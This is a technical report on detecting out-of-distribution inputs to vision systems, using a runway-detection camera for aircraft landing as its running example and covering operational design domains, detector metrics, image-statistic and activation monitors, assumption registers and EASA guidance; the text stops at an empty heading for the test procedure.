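# Perturbation testing and runtime assumption monitoring for detecting out-of-distribution inputs to vision systems

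## Background: distribution shift, perturbations and runtime monitors

A vision model turns an image into an answer, such as a label or a box around an object. Developers fit it to a training set of images whose answers they already know. It usually works well on new images that resemble that set, but in use it will also receive images that do not. Engineers use perturbation testing and runtime monitors to deal with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs that do not come from the distribution behind the training data. Perturbation testing means altering images with noise, blur or synthetic fog and measuring how much worse the model does. A runtime monitor runs beside the model in operation, checks its inputs, internal activity or outputs, and raises an alarm when they look wrong.

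### A runway camera outside its conditions

Consider a camera that looks ahead from a landing aircraft. A neural network draws a box around the runway in each frame, and later stages work out the aircraft's position from where the runway sits in the image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a detector of this kind and listed the conditions under which it should work:

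- the runway has distinctive markings, such as a centreline and the "piano" stripes near its end;
- the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway;
- the whole runway is visible in the image;
- the landing takes place in clear daylight, without fog, rain or other bad weather.

An aircraft is in the approach cone when it is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to either side, with roll, pitch and yaw each within its own limits.

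A list like this, which states the conditions under which a system is designed to work, is called an operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from automated driving, and the European aviation regulator EASA has adapted it for machine-learning components. The training data may not match the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 synthetic training images in LARD, a public runway dataset, and found that only 7,868 lay inside the cone. They discarded the others before training.

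A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Fog, dirt on the lens, and a type of runway missing from the training set, such as a grass strip, each produce one.

Fog, dirt and night cause covariate shift, in which the distribution of images p(x) changes but p(y | x), the relation between an image x and its right answer y, does not. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 1,000 real images, none of them taken at night. They measured its average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more runways, draws fewer false boxes and fits its boxes more tightly. The detector scored 58.60 out of 100 on 200 real daytime photographs from eight airports absent from training, and 15.21 on 200 real night photographs from the same airports. Some of that drop may come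 from runways being harder to see in the dark, but probably not most of it, because a second detector trained only on simulator images, half of them night scenes, scored 57.55 by day and 43.22 at night.

Distribution shift can occur even when the weather stays the same. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026) rendered the same landing approaches with five different tools, all in good conditions, and found that a detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four tools.

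The grass strip is a case of semantic shift, a shift in what the images contain. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses "semantic shift" only for familiar categories with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the training images date from summer, and "novelty" for objects outside every category the model knows. The wider usage, which includes both, is simpler for a runway camera. An ordinary runway at an airport the model has never seen is a much milder shift. All 79 runways in the test set of Dario and colleagues were absent from training, but that alone does not make every one of them OOD.

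The ODD excludes only some of these cases. Fog violates the fourth condition, and the grass strip violates the first. A smear in the corner of the frame, well away from the runway, violates none of them, though no training image contained one.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is acceptably accurate, whether or not they are in-distribution. Neither the ODD nor the training distribution determines whether a model gets a particular image right, and two models trained on the same data will generally have different scopes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a classifier f as the set of all x for which f(x) equals the true answer. A detector's box never matches the true one exactly, so someone has to decide what counts as accurate. Dario and colleagues accept a box when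 its overlap with the true box is at least 0.7 of the area the two cover together, and they count the whole image as an error if the detector misses a runway or draws a box where there is none.

Using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Guérin and colleagues show that an OOD input can be within a classifier's scope and an in-distribution input can be outside it. They multiplied the brightness of the test images by up to four. At the highest setting, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 to 37.9 per cent, but it still correctly labelled a badly overexposed image of a cat, which was OOD. It also misclassified an unaltered test photograph of a frog, which was in-distribution.

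Similarly, a detector can find runways just outside the approach cone. Bougacha and colleagues trained a detector with only the runways inside their ODD as targets, and it still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways just outside it. A monitor that rejected everything outside the ODD would have discarded those detections.

The brightness experiment also shows that "OOD" is hard to define. At a brightness factor of two, accuracy is still 80.4 per cent, and it is not obvious whether those images are out of distribution. Guérin and colleagues point out that, strictly, only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. In practice, researchers treat the held-out test set as in-distribution and some other collection as OOD, and much depends on which collection they choose.

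Authors also disagree about what "OOD detection" covers. Dario and colleagues reserve the term for checks on the input alone, because an alarm based on the network's activations or outputs could mean either that the image is unusual or that the network misinterpreted an ordinary one. They call detectors that use activations or outputs out-of-model-scope monitors. Much of the literature applies "OOD detection" to any detector meant to flag unfamiliar inputs, whatever signal it uses, and this report does the same.

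### Corruptions, adversarial perturbations and their two uses

A corruption is a non-adversarial change to an image, such as noise, blur or synthetic fog, generated without using the model and applied at a chosen severity. Dario and colleagues used five corruptions (brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian noise) at three severities each to represent camera faults and changes in weather and lighting.

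An adversarial perturbation depends on the model it targets. For an image x with right answer y, the attacker looks for the change d that makes the model's error L(x + d, y) as large as possible while the size of d stays below a bound e. When e is small, the altered image can look unchanged to a person. Attackers can also alter the scene itself. Ferreira and colleagues cite the example of black lines painted on a road so that a driving model takes them for a lane.

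A perturbation family is the set of all perturbations that one procedure produces as its parameters vary. Gaussian noise at every strength is one family, and synthetic fog at every density is another.

Perturbations have two uses. Before deployment, a tester applies them to images with known answers to imitate hazards, then counts the errors or how many of them a monitor catches. In operation, a monitor can apply a small perturbation to each incoming image as a probe and check how the output responds. The right answer is unknown at that moment, and anything wrong with the image is already there. The probe relies on the hypothesis, stated by Ferreira and colleagues, that the output for a valid input should be robust to small changes. For the runway camera, a monitor might compress each frame slightly and run the detector again to see whether the box moves. Each probe requires at least one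 more pass through the network, which is a burden on an aircraft's computer.

The same operation, such as blurring an image, can be used to test a detector's robustness or to help a runtime monitor identify unfamiliar inputs. Good results in one use are weak evidence of good results in the other. A detector may stay accurate on blurred images even if its response to blur doesn't help a monitor identify unfamiliar inputs.

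### Where a monitor attaches

A runtime monitor can take its signal from four places.

- **The input.** The monitor examines the image before the model processes it. It might compare brightness or edge content with the range found in the training images, or use a second network that has learned to reconstruct such images and reconstructs strange ones badly. Ferreira and colleagues judge traditional image statistics good at finding sensor defects and changes in light or weather, and poor at finding unfamiliar content.
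- **The activations.** These are the numbers that the network's inner layers compute on the way to an answer. One simple monitor records the range of values each unit took on the training images and raises an alarm when a new image pushes some unit outside its range. Activations carry more information about how the network has processed the image, but nobody has a dependable rule for choosing the layer.
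- **The output.** A monitor can check the model's confidence, or check that a runway does not flicker in and out of successive frames. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a stricter check, on whether the runway corners a network predicts are compatible with the known constraints of the landing. Runtime probes belong here too, since they compare outputs.
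- **Other sensors.** Satellite navigation and an inertial unit can establish whether the aircraft is inside the approach cone without using the image at all. A second camera can confirm or contradict the first.

An assumption monitor, such as the check on the approach cone, checks one stated condition on which the model's test results or proofs depend. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) surveyed published methods in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* and concluded that no single monitor covers every risk. Dario and colleagues combined three monitors on the runway detector, which improved safety but caused many false alarms.

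### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

In most classifiers, the last layer gives each class a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Engineers commonly read the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, as the model's confidence. Object detectors attach a comparable score to each box. Rejecting every low-confidence answer would be convenient, but it is not enough by itself.

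Softmax normalises scores, but it doesn't guarantee that answers with 90 per cent confidence are right nine times in ten. Networks are often overconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy can widen when the images change. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, noise inflated confidence the most, with mean confidence exceeding accuracy by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) found that the uncertainty estimates of the network in the landing system that checks runway corners were slightly overconfident even on nominal images.

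A network's confidence can fall less on unfamiliar content than on corrupted images, even when accuracy falls equally. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to recognise broad categories such as "dog" from some subtypes and tested them on others. For one standard network on their largest dataset, accuracy was 91.0 per cent on familiar subtypes and 60.7 per cent on unfamiliar ones, while mean confidence fell from 93.4 to 82.3 per cent. They then corrupted images of the familiar subtypes until accuracy had dropped by the same amount. Averaged over four datasets, corruption lowered confidence by 17.3 points and unfamiliar subtypes lowered it by 9.9. A runway detector might well behave the same way, losing less confidence over an unusual-looking runway than in fog that reduces its accuracy equally, though nobody ran this comparison on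 runways.

Confidence can miss errors partly for a geometric reason. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) analyses a classifier whose second-to-last layer describes each image with 768 numbers, from which a single confidence value is computed. At any given image, a small shift in these features changes confidence to first order along only one direction. Small shifts in the 767 directions perpendicular to it leave confidence almost unchanged. The argument applies only to small shifts, and it does not identify which of the 767 directions carry information about errors, a question Shin and Kim leave to experiment. It does imply that a system that automatically accepts confident answers can pass on errors that other measurements on the same network might have caught.

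### Two scores for a detector

Most detectors score how unusual each image is and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers compare detectors mainly by two metrics.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95 per cent of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

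Suppose a detector scores five images of runway approaches in clear daylight at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five foggy ones at 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. There are 25 ways to pair a foggy image with a clear one, and the AUROC is the fraction of those pairs in which the foggy image scores higher. The foggy image scoring 4 outscores three of the clear ones, those scoring 6 and 7 outscore four each, and those scoring 9 and 10 outscore all five. The foggy image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

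For FPR@95, accepting at least 95 per cent of five clear images means accepting all five, so the threshold must be just above 8. The detector then accepts the foggy images at 4, 6 and 7 as normal, and FPR@95 is 60 per cent. A detector can therefore have an AUROC that looks respectable and still accept most foggy images. The cause here is the one clear image at 8, perhaps taken facing a low sun. If it had scored 5.5, AUROC would have risen to 0.92 and FPR@95 would have fallen to 20 per cent.

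The term false positive rate (FPR) is easy to misread here because it treats "in-distribution" as the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts. Ferreira and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which a false positive is a valid input that the monitor rejects. They list the share of invalid inputs caught at the same threshold, which is 100 per cent minus the FPR as first defined, or 40 per cent in the example.

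Both figures work equally well for other groups, such as a model's errors and its correct answers. Su and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates the two, and found that AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on unseen subtypes in most of their datasets. Recalibration cannot reverse this drop because it rescales confidence without changing the order of the images.

### What a test can reveal

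The AUROC of 0.84 was measured on foggy images. The detector's AUROC and the model's accuracy may both be quite different if the five foggy images are replaced with five images of grass strips. A test can only reveal failures under the perturbations applied. For runways, the choice of perturbations is still narrow. Bougacha and colleagues limited their dataset to good weather partly because some of their image sources cannot render other conditions.

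Coverage is the extent to which the perturbation families used in testing represent the shifts the system meets in operation. The comparison between corrupted images and unseen subtypes is a reason not to assume good coverage, since a confidence threshold that looks adequate on blurred and noisy images could miss far more errors on unfamiliar content. Anyone who builds or assesses a runway camera has to ask whether noise, blur, synthetic fog and adversarial perturbations resemble the conditions on real approaches closely enough for the test results to carry over, and what evidence could answer this before the aircraft depends on the camera.

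## Turning a model's assumptions into runtime checks

Suppose a detector finds the runway in 95 per cent of test images. That figure carries over to a real approach only if the conditions in those images also hold there. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes an assumption as the bridge between the test and the real approach. If a property holds for the model and its data, and the assumptions hold for the aircraft and its surroundings, then the property holds for the aircraft. When an assumption fails, the detector may still work, but the test result is no longer a reason to expect it to.

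### The assumption register

An assumption register is a table with one row for each condition that a test result or proof depends on. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey covering robots and other physical systems, lists what each row needs: the assumption, the signal that reveals a violation, how often that signal updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person or system with authority to resolve the event.

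1. Collect the conditions from the ODD, the test plan, any proofs, and the process that produced the training images.
2. Rewrite each condition so that some observation could show it to be false. Li and colleagues left statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" out of their survey because nothing would count as a violation. "Good weather" has the same defect until someone gives a visibility in metres.
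3. Find a signal that changes when the condition fails, preferably one that does not come from the model under supervision, and note how often it updates.
4. Set the threshold, including how many bad readings it takes to raise an alarm.
5. Work backwards from the hazard to the deadline. An alarm that arrives after the last safe moment to act is useless.
6. Decide what happens when the monitor itself fails, for instance because its data are stale or its service has stopped.
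7. Run the same check over the training and test images.

Here is such a register for the runway camera. The assumptions are the four ODD conditions that Dario and colleagues published. The signals, thresholds and times are illustrative.

| Assumption | Signal | Update rate | Threshold | Response and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway | Satellite position, inertial attitude, runway database | 10 per second | Any cone limit exceeded, or a second runway qualifies, for 3 readings | Flight computer stops using the camera within 0.5 s |
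| The runway has distinctive markings | Markings listed in the runway database | Once per approach | No entry, or no centreline and "piano" stripes listed | Crew leaves the camera off; decided before 3 nautical miles |
| The whole runway is visible | Runway corners projected into the image from position and attitude; the detector's box | Every frame | A projected corner outside the frame, or a poor match between box and projection, in 3 of 5 frames | Flight computer reverts to other navigation within 0.5 s |
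| Clear daylight, no fog, rain or other bad weather | Sun elevation; airport weather report; image statistics | Once per approach; each new report; every frame | Sun or visibility below a set limit, or an extreme statistic in 5 of 10 frames | Crew receives an alert within 1 s and decides whether to continue without the camera |

Filling in the table shows which checks are weak. The check on runway markings uses only a database record, so it passes even when snow covers the paint. The weather report may be half an hour old, and it describes conditions at the airport rather than three miles out.

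An aircraft also keeps moving during the time allowed for detection and response. At 70 metres per second, it crosses the cone, from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles out, in about 77 seconds. Three bad readings at ten per second take 0.3 seconds and the response takes another 0.5, so the aircraft flies 56 metres on a suspect position. That hardly matters at the far end of the cone, but at the near end, 148 metres out, it is more than a third of the remaining distance.

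The last step, checking the data, is easy to skip. When Dario and colleagues checked the LARD training set, only 7,868 of the 12,212 images, or 64 per cent, were inside the ODD's approach cone. The share that met the whole ODD could be lower, because the cone is one of four conditions and they could not check the other three. Each LARD image comes with the airport, the runway, the aircraft's position and attitude and an estimated time of day, but nothing about weather or lighting. A model trained on the whole set would have learned partly from views it was never meant to handle, and a monitor fitted to the same images would have treated those views as normal.

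### What EASA asks for

EASA's *Concept Paper* (2024) on machine learning lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions among the limits that a component's ODD can set. Dario and colleagues cite EASA's guidance to support monitoring for OOD inputs in operation and collecting training data to represent an ODD specified beforehand. The LARD check shows how far data collection can depart from the latter practice.

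In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Under that heading it lists robustness testing and performance monitoring, among other things. Such evidence has little bearing on an aircraft that has left the domain unnoticed, so ODD monitoring fits naturally into an applicant's case.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning a system's operational assumptions into requirements for a learned component. It identifies traceability as a particular difficulty because the developer must link the operational domain of the whole system to the ODD of the component, and the ODD to the network. A register can record part of that link if each row names the system condition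 it comes from and the data that represent it.

The formal rules are not yet final. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal had a three-month consultation, with a second proposal planned for 2026.

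### Rules on position and attitude

The cone check is the simplest of the four kinds of monitor. A computer uses the aircraft's satellite navigation position to calculate its distance along the track, vertical path angle and lateral path angle relative to a runway. It compares these three values, along with roll, pitch and yaw from the inertial unit, with their limits. Roll and yaw must each stay within 10 degrees either way, and pitch between 8 degrees nose-down and level. The computer repeats this for every nearby runway and passes the frame if all six values are within limits for exactly one of them.

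An aircraft 2,000 metres out, 120 metres up and 60 metres to one side has a vertical angle of 3.4 degrees and a lateral angle of 1.7 degrees, so it passes the check. At 140 metres up, its vertical angle is 4.0 degrees, which exceeds the 3.8-degree limit, so it fails.

Because these rules are explicit and use measured quantities, engineers can verify them by ordinary means, and Dario and colleagues list the prospect of certification as an advantage. However, the check depends on accurate navigation data. If the angles and the distance refer to the same point on the runway, the permitted band of heights is about 156 metres deep at 3 nautical miles and about 4 metres deep at 0.08 nautical miles. An altitude error of 3 metres is therefore harmless at the start of the approach but can decide the result at the end. The check is also somewhat circular, because it needs a position from another source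 when the camera's purpose is to supply one. It works where a coarse position is enough to show that the aircraft is in the cone, but becomes doubtful close to the runway, where the camera would be most useful.

The rule also does not use the image. When Dario and colleagues added fog, blur and noise to their test images, the position and attitude data stayed the same, so the cone check could not have detected these changes.

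### Image statistics

Checking the image itself takes a few simple measurements. Dario and colleagues adapted their four-step method from Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), whose *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* includes results from a flight test.

1. For every training image, compute the brightness, the colour saturation, the entropy (how evenly the pixels spread over the available intensities) and the amount of edges.
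2. Fit a beta distribution to each of the four sets of values. This is a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to x^(a−1)(1−x)^(b−1), where a and b set the shape.
3. Cut off the extreme tails of each curve, for instance at the 1 per cent quantile.
4. In operation, compute the same four numbers for each frame and raise an alarm if any of them falls in a tail.

In a made-up example, brightness, scaled from 0 to 1, has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.05 over the training images. The matching beta distribution has a = b = 2, and cutting 1 per cent from each end leaves an accepted range from 0.059 to 0.941. A night frame with brightness 0.03 raises an alarm, but a dusk frame with brightness 0.10 does not, even if the detector's accuracy has already begun to fall.

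The tails set a minimum rate of false alarms. Cutting 1 per cent from each end of four independent statistics would make 7.8 per cent of ordinary images trigger the monitor. At ten frames a second, that is an alarm almost every second, so the register requires five bad frames out of ten. This helps less than it would if frames were independent, because successive frames look alike, and when one falls in a tail, its neighbours are likely to as well.

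The monitor also checks each of the four statistics against a separate range, so it accepts any combination of values within those ranges, including combinations that never occurred in training. The statistics don't describe what the image shows, so a grass strip on a bright day may pass as normal.

### Activation monitors

A monitor can get closer to an image's content by checking the network's internal activations. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain three ways to decide whether a set of activations is familiar.

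Box abstraction records the lowest and highest value that each chosen neuron took over the training images. For example, if six training images give two neurons the activations (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3), (7, 8), (8, 7) and (8, 9), the box runs from 1 to 8 on the first neuron and from 1 to 9 on the second. The monitor raises an alarm for a new image at (9, 8), which is outside the box, but not for one at (2, 8), which is inside even though no training image produced similar activations.

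Clustering the training points before drawing boxes removes that blind spot. The six points form two groups. One group's box covers 1 to 2 on the first coordinate and 1 to 3 on the second, and the other's covers 7 to 8 and 7 to 9. The point (2, 8) is outside both. The designer must choose how many clusters to use, and with one cluster per training image, the monitor would reject nearly every new input.

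Dario and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for their runway detector. For each box the detector draws, the monitor takes one set of activations from a late layer. It learns its clusters only from correct detections, so that activations typical of mistakes do not count as familiar. If the detector misses the runway and draws no boxes, the monitor cannot catch the error because it has no activations to check.

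A monitor based on neuron activation patterns keeps less information. It reduces each neuron to a 1 if its value is above a threshold, usually zero, and a 0 otherwise, so activations of 0.7, −0.2, 3.1 and −1.5 become the word 1010. It stores every word that occurred in training and raises an alarm on any other. A compact data structure called a binary decision diagram can look up a word in time proportional to the number of neurons, or a graphics processor can compare the word with all the stored ones in parallel. The method cannot detect when an active neuron's value is far higher than it ever was in training, because all values above the threshold become 1.

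The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how neurons vary together. If the training activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance of a new activation vector z is

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

Suppose two neurons each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. An image with activations (1.5, 1.5) has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 from the mean, while an image with activations (1.5, −1.5) has a distance of 6.7. A single box would very probably accept both images, because each neuron is only 1.5 standard deviations from its mean in both cases.

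The threshold is hard to choose. If a single neuron's activations follow a Gaussian distribution, only 0.3 per cent of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. Real activations may not follow that distribution, so Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality as a safer basis. It holds for any distribution with a finite variance, and under it up to 11 per cent of values can lie that far from the mean.

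### Consistency over time

A detector's outputs should also be consistent from frame to frame. The detection should not flicker, and the runway should grow in the image as the aircraft approaches. At 70 metres per second and ten frames a second, the aircraft moves 7 metres between frames, so at a distance of 1,000 metres the box around the runway should grow by about 0.7 per cent per frame. If it grows by 20 per cent, at least one of the two boxes is wrong.

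Cheng and colleagues describe two general versions of this check. In the first, engineers write rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, and software tests the stream of positions, labels and confidence scores against them. This check slows down sharply as the number of objects in a frame rises, but that matters little with a single runway. The second version divides the image into regions and records which object sizes occur in each region in the labelled training data. A detection with an unrecorded size or position triggers an alarm.

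These checks need neither access to the network's internals nor ground truth, but they miss persistent errors. A detector that mistakes a parallel taxiway for the runway may track it smoothly throughout the descent, with a bounding box that grows at the expected rate. The check against projected corners, in the third row of the register, would be more likely to catch this error, provided the position data are accurate enough to distinguish the taxiway from the runway.

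### Monitors that tolerate small perturbations

Sensor noise changes every frame slightly, and a monitor with tight boundaries will raise alarms over changes that do no harm. Designers can build in tolerance, and Cheng and colleagues describe a way to do so for each kind of boundary:

- for a box, extend every side by a small margin δ;
- for activation patterns, accept any word that differs from a stored one in at most κ positions;
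- for ranges based on standard deviations, raise an alarm only when more than a set number of neurons are out of range.

Tolerating a few violations before raising an alarm can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches 100 independent neurons, each with a 0.3 per cent chance of being out of range on an ordinary image. If one violation is enough to trigger an alarm, the monitor will raise false alarms on 26 per cent of ordinary images. If it tolerates two violations, the rate falls to about 0.4 per cent.

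A stricter design guarantees that the monitor raises no alarm on a training image if each pixel changes by at most e. For each training image, the designer computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's value under such changes and builds the box from those bounds. If a first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of pixels, its value can move by at most e times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights 2 and −1 and e = 0.1, that is 0.3 in either direction. Passing these ranges through the later layers gives a box guaranteed to contain the neuron values of every perturbed training image, though the ranges are usually wider than necessary and become less precise with each layer.

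The guarantee applies only to training images and their near neighbours. A frame from a new but ordinary approach differs from every training image by far more than a small e, so the monitor can still raise a false alarm on it.

Tolerance makes the monitor less sensitive to harmful changes as well as harmless ones. In the two-cluster example, a margin of 0.3 means that an image at (2.2, 2) no longer raises an alarm, whether camera noise or an unfamiliar runway put it there. The accepted region also grows quickly with the number of neurons. Extending a box by a tenth of its width at both ends of each dimension increases the area by 44 per cent for two neurons, and the volume 38-fold for twenty. With patterns of 64 neurons, each stored word covers only itself at κ = 0, but 65 words at κ = 1 and 2,081 at κ = 2. These figures measure the size of the accepted region, while the number of missed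 errors depends on where unfamiliar images fall. Cheng and colleagues report no measurements of the lost sensitivity, so a developer has to measure it by testing the monitor at several tolerances on images that cause errors.

Runtime probes, which add a perturbation of their own, work on a different principle.

### When a proof depends on the assumptions

So far, a violated assumption has meant that a test result may not apply. In assumption monitoring in the strict sense, engineers first prove mathematically that a system is safe if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, and monitors then check these assumptions while the system operates.

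The box monitor can serve this purpose. Proving something about a whole vision network is very hard, because the input has as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. Cheng and colleagues describe a proof that covers only the later layers. The engineer draws a box around the activations at some middle layer and proves that no point in the box leads to an output in a defined set of dangerous outputs. In operation, the monitor checks that each frame's activations are inside the box. If they are, the output is not in the dangerous set. The output can still be wrong, because the earlier layers may turn a foggy image into activations that fall inside the box, and the proof excludes only the outputs listed as dangerous. Adding a margin δ also makes the proof harder, because it must cover a larger box.

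Many assumptions cannot be observed directly, so a monitor can only estimate how likely they are to hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) verify the system under explicit assumptions, build a monitor for each one that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and combine the confidences into a single number. Before combining the confidences, they calibrate each monitor by fitting a correction curve to recorded runs for which they know whether the assumption held. When a calibrated monitor outputs 0.8, its assumption should hold about 80 per cent of the time.

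Suppose the proof needs two assumptions from the runway register, the approach cone and full visibility, and their monitors output 0.9 and 0.8. If the assumptions are independent and the monitors are well calibrated, the probability that both assumptions hold is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Without assuming independence, we can say only that the probability that both assumptions hold is between 0.7 and 0.8. It is 0.8 if the cone assumption fails only when visibility also fails, perhaps because a gust both displaces the aircraft and swings the runway out of frame. It is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7 if the two never fail together.

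Averaging is a poor way to combine the monitors' confidences, because the average of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.85, and the joint probability can't be higher than 0.8. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the average gap between the combined confidence and the true probability, given certain independence conditions. If two monitors are each miscalibrated by at most 0.05 and their readings have a standard deviation of 0.2, the limit works out to 0.14 for the product and 0.60 for an equally weighted average.

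They call the independence assumption conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violation, but the reverse is true for two conditions that must both hold. A shared cause, such as the gust, makes the product of 0.72 too low, which is the safe direction. The product is too high when failures tend to exclude each other, as fog and low-sun glare do. Their warning does apply to redundant equipment, where one working sensor out of two is enough. With the same confidences, independence gives a probability of 0.98 that at least one sensor works, but a shared cause can lower this to 0.9.

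Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems with neural-network controllers. The first was a car with a weak engine that had to rock back and forth to climb a hill within 110 steps. Its proof assumed that the combination of starting position and sensor noise was suitable, and that the car's motion matched the model for the gentler of two slopes. The second was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Its proof assumed that the vehicle had a suitable position and heading, and that its motion matched the model. A stuck fin violated the second assumption in a third of the runs. They recorded 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle.

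The table gives the results for predicting whether a run would be safe. AUROC measures how well the confidence separates safe outcomes from unsafe ones. The calibration gap is the average difference between the confidence and the observed frequency of safe outcomes.

| Confidence used | Car: AUROC | Car: calibration gap | Vehicle: AUROC | Vehicle: calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State assumption alone | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.796 | 0.111 |
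| Motion-model assumption alone | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.659 | 0.239 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.821 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.223 | 0.807 | 0.188 |
| Logistic regression | 0.764 | 0.129 | 0.829 | 0.079 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.760 | 0.328 | 0.917 | 0.140 |

The product did better than either monitor alone on both systems, and better than the average, as the theory predicts. The last two methods need recordings of both monitors together, so the monitors can't be developed separately. The Bayesian estimate separated outcomes very well for the vehicle but had the worst calibration for the car.

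A proof that a system is safe when its assumptions hold does not show what happens when they fail. If most runs stayed safe after a violation, the monitors would raise many needless alarms. In these studies, violations usually did signal danger, since only 18 per cent of the car's runs and 6 per cent of the vehicle's were safe when the assumptions failed.

Overconfidence was harder to remove. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for it. For the vehicle, the product's maximum overstatement of safety fell from 0.184 to −0.08, so it no longer overstated safety at any confidence level, but the average calibration gap rose from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, the maximum overstatement barely changed (0.180 to 0.176) because one monitor remained overconfident in its highest readings. The researchers suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than as the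 final check on safety.

Neither system used a camera. Each controller received two measured numbers, such as a range and a heading, and the engineers had equations relating those numbers to the true state. Nobody has such equations for how fog alters the activations of a runway detector. The proven limits also cover only two assumptions, and the runway register has four. If four monitors each give a confidence of 0.9, the product is only 0.66, so a system that required a combined confidence of 0.8 would reject frames on which every monitor's confidence was fairly high.

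### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

A register can contain only the conditions its authors thought of, and any condition it leaves out has no signal, threshold or response. The published runway ODD, for example, doesn't mention a smear on the lens, a camera that has shifted in its mount, or a software update that changes how the camera sharpens its images.

Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and found that papers often underspecify assumptions about sensing and perception and rarely state assumptions about neural networks at all. A vision-based landing system depends heavily on both kinds of assumption. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues write that developers of complex systems often formalise only part of the operational design domain (ODD) and leave the rest implicit in the data they happened to collect.

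Learned monitors, including the image statistics and activation monitors above, can detect some conditions that nobody named because they compare each frame with the training images as a whole. For example, a new sharpening filter might well push the amount of edges into the tail of its training distribution. But these monitors respond only to what they measure. The smear in the corner of the frame barely changes the average brightness, and if the network ignores that corner, the activations may not change either. Missing the smear would be harmless until the runway drifted behind it.

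Learned monitors also assume that the training images represent the conditions in which the model works. The monitor accepts views outside the ODD if the data are too broad, as LARD was before Dario and colleagues removed a third of it, and rejects harmless new views if they are too narrow. Schotschneider and colleagues judge input monitors effective against obvious anomalies but weak against subtler ones such as rare environmental conditions, which a register is also likely to omit. None of the sixteen methods they tabulate used runway images, and most of the evidence comes from handwritten digits, small photographs and street scenes.

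Simulation can also help find missing assumptions. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that treats the trained system as a black box and runs it through many simulated situations. It then learns a decision tree that predicts when the system will behave properly. Where the tree's predictions don't match the system's behavior, the method runs more simulations and refines the tree. This can reveal harmful combinations of conditions that no engineer would have written down, such as a wet runway with the sun low behind the aircraft, but only if the simulator can vary those conditions.

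A learned monitor's alarm does not identify which assumption has failed, so the system has to respond in a general way, such as by ignoring the camera until the alarm clears. If every written check passed on the frame that triggered the alarm, engineers should afterwards find out what was unusual about the image and consider adding a row to the register.

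## Testing the model with noise, blur, weather effects and adversarial perturbations

A tester has to find out how far each condition in the assumption register can degrade before the detector fails, and whether a monitor raises an alarm in time.

### The test procedure

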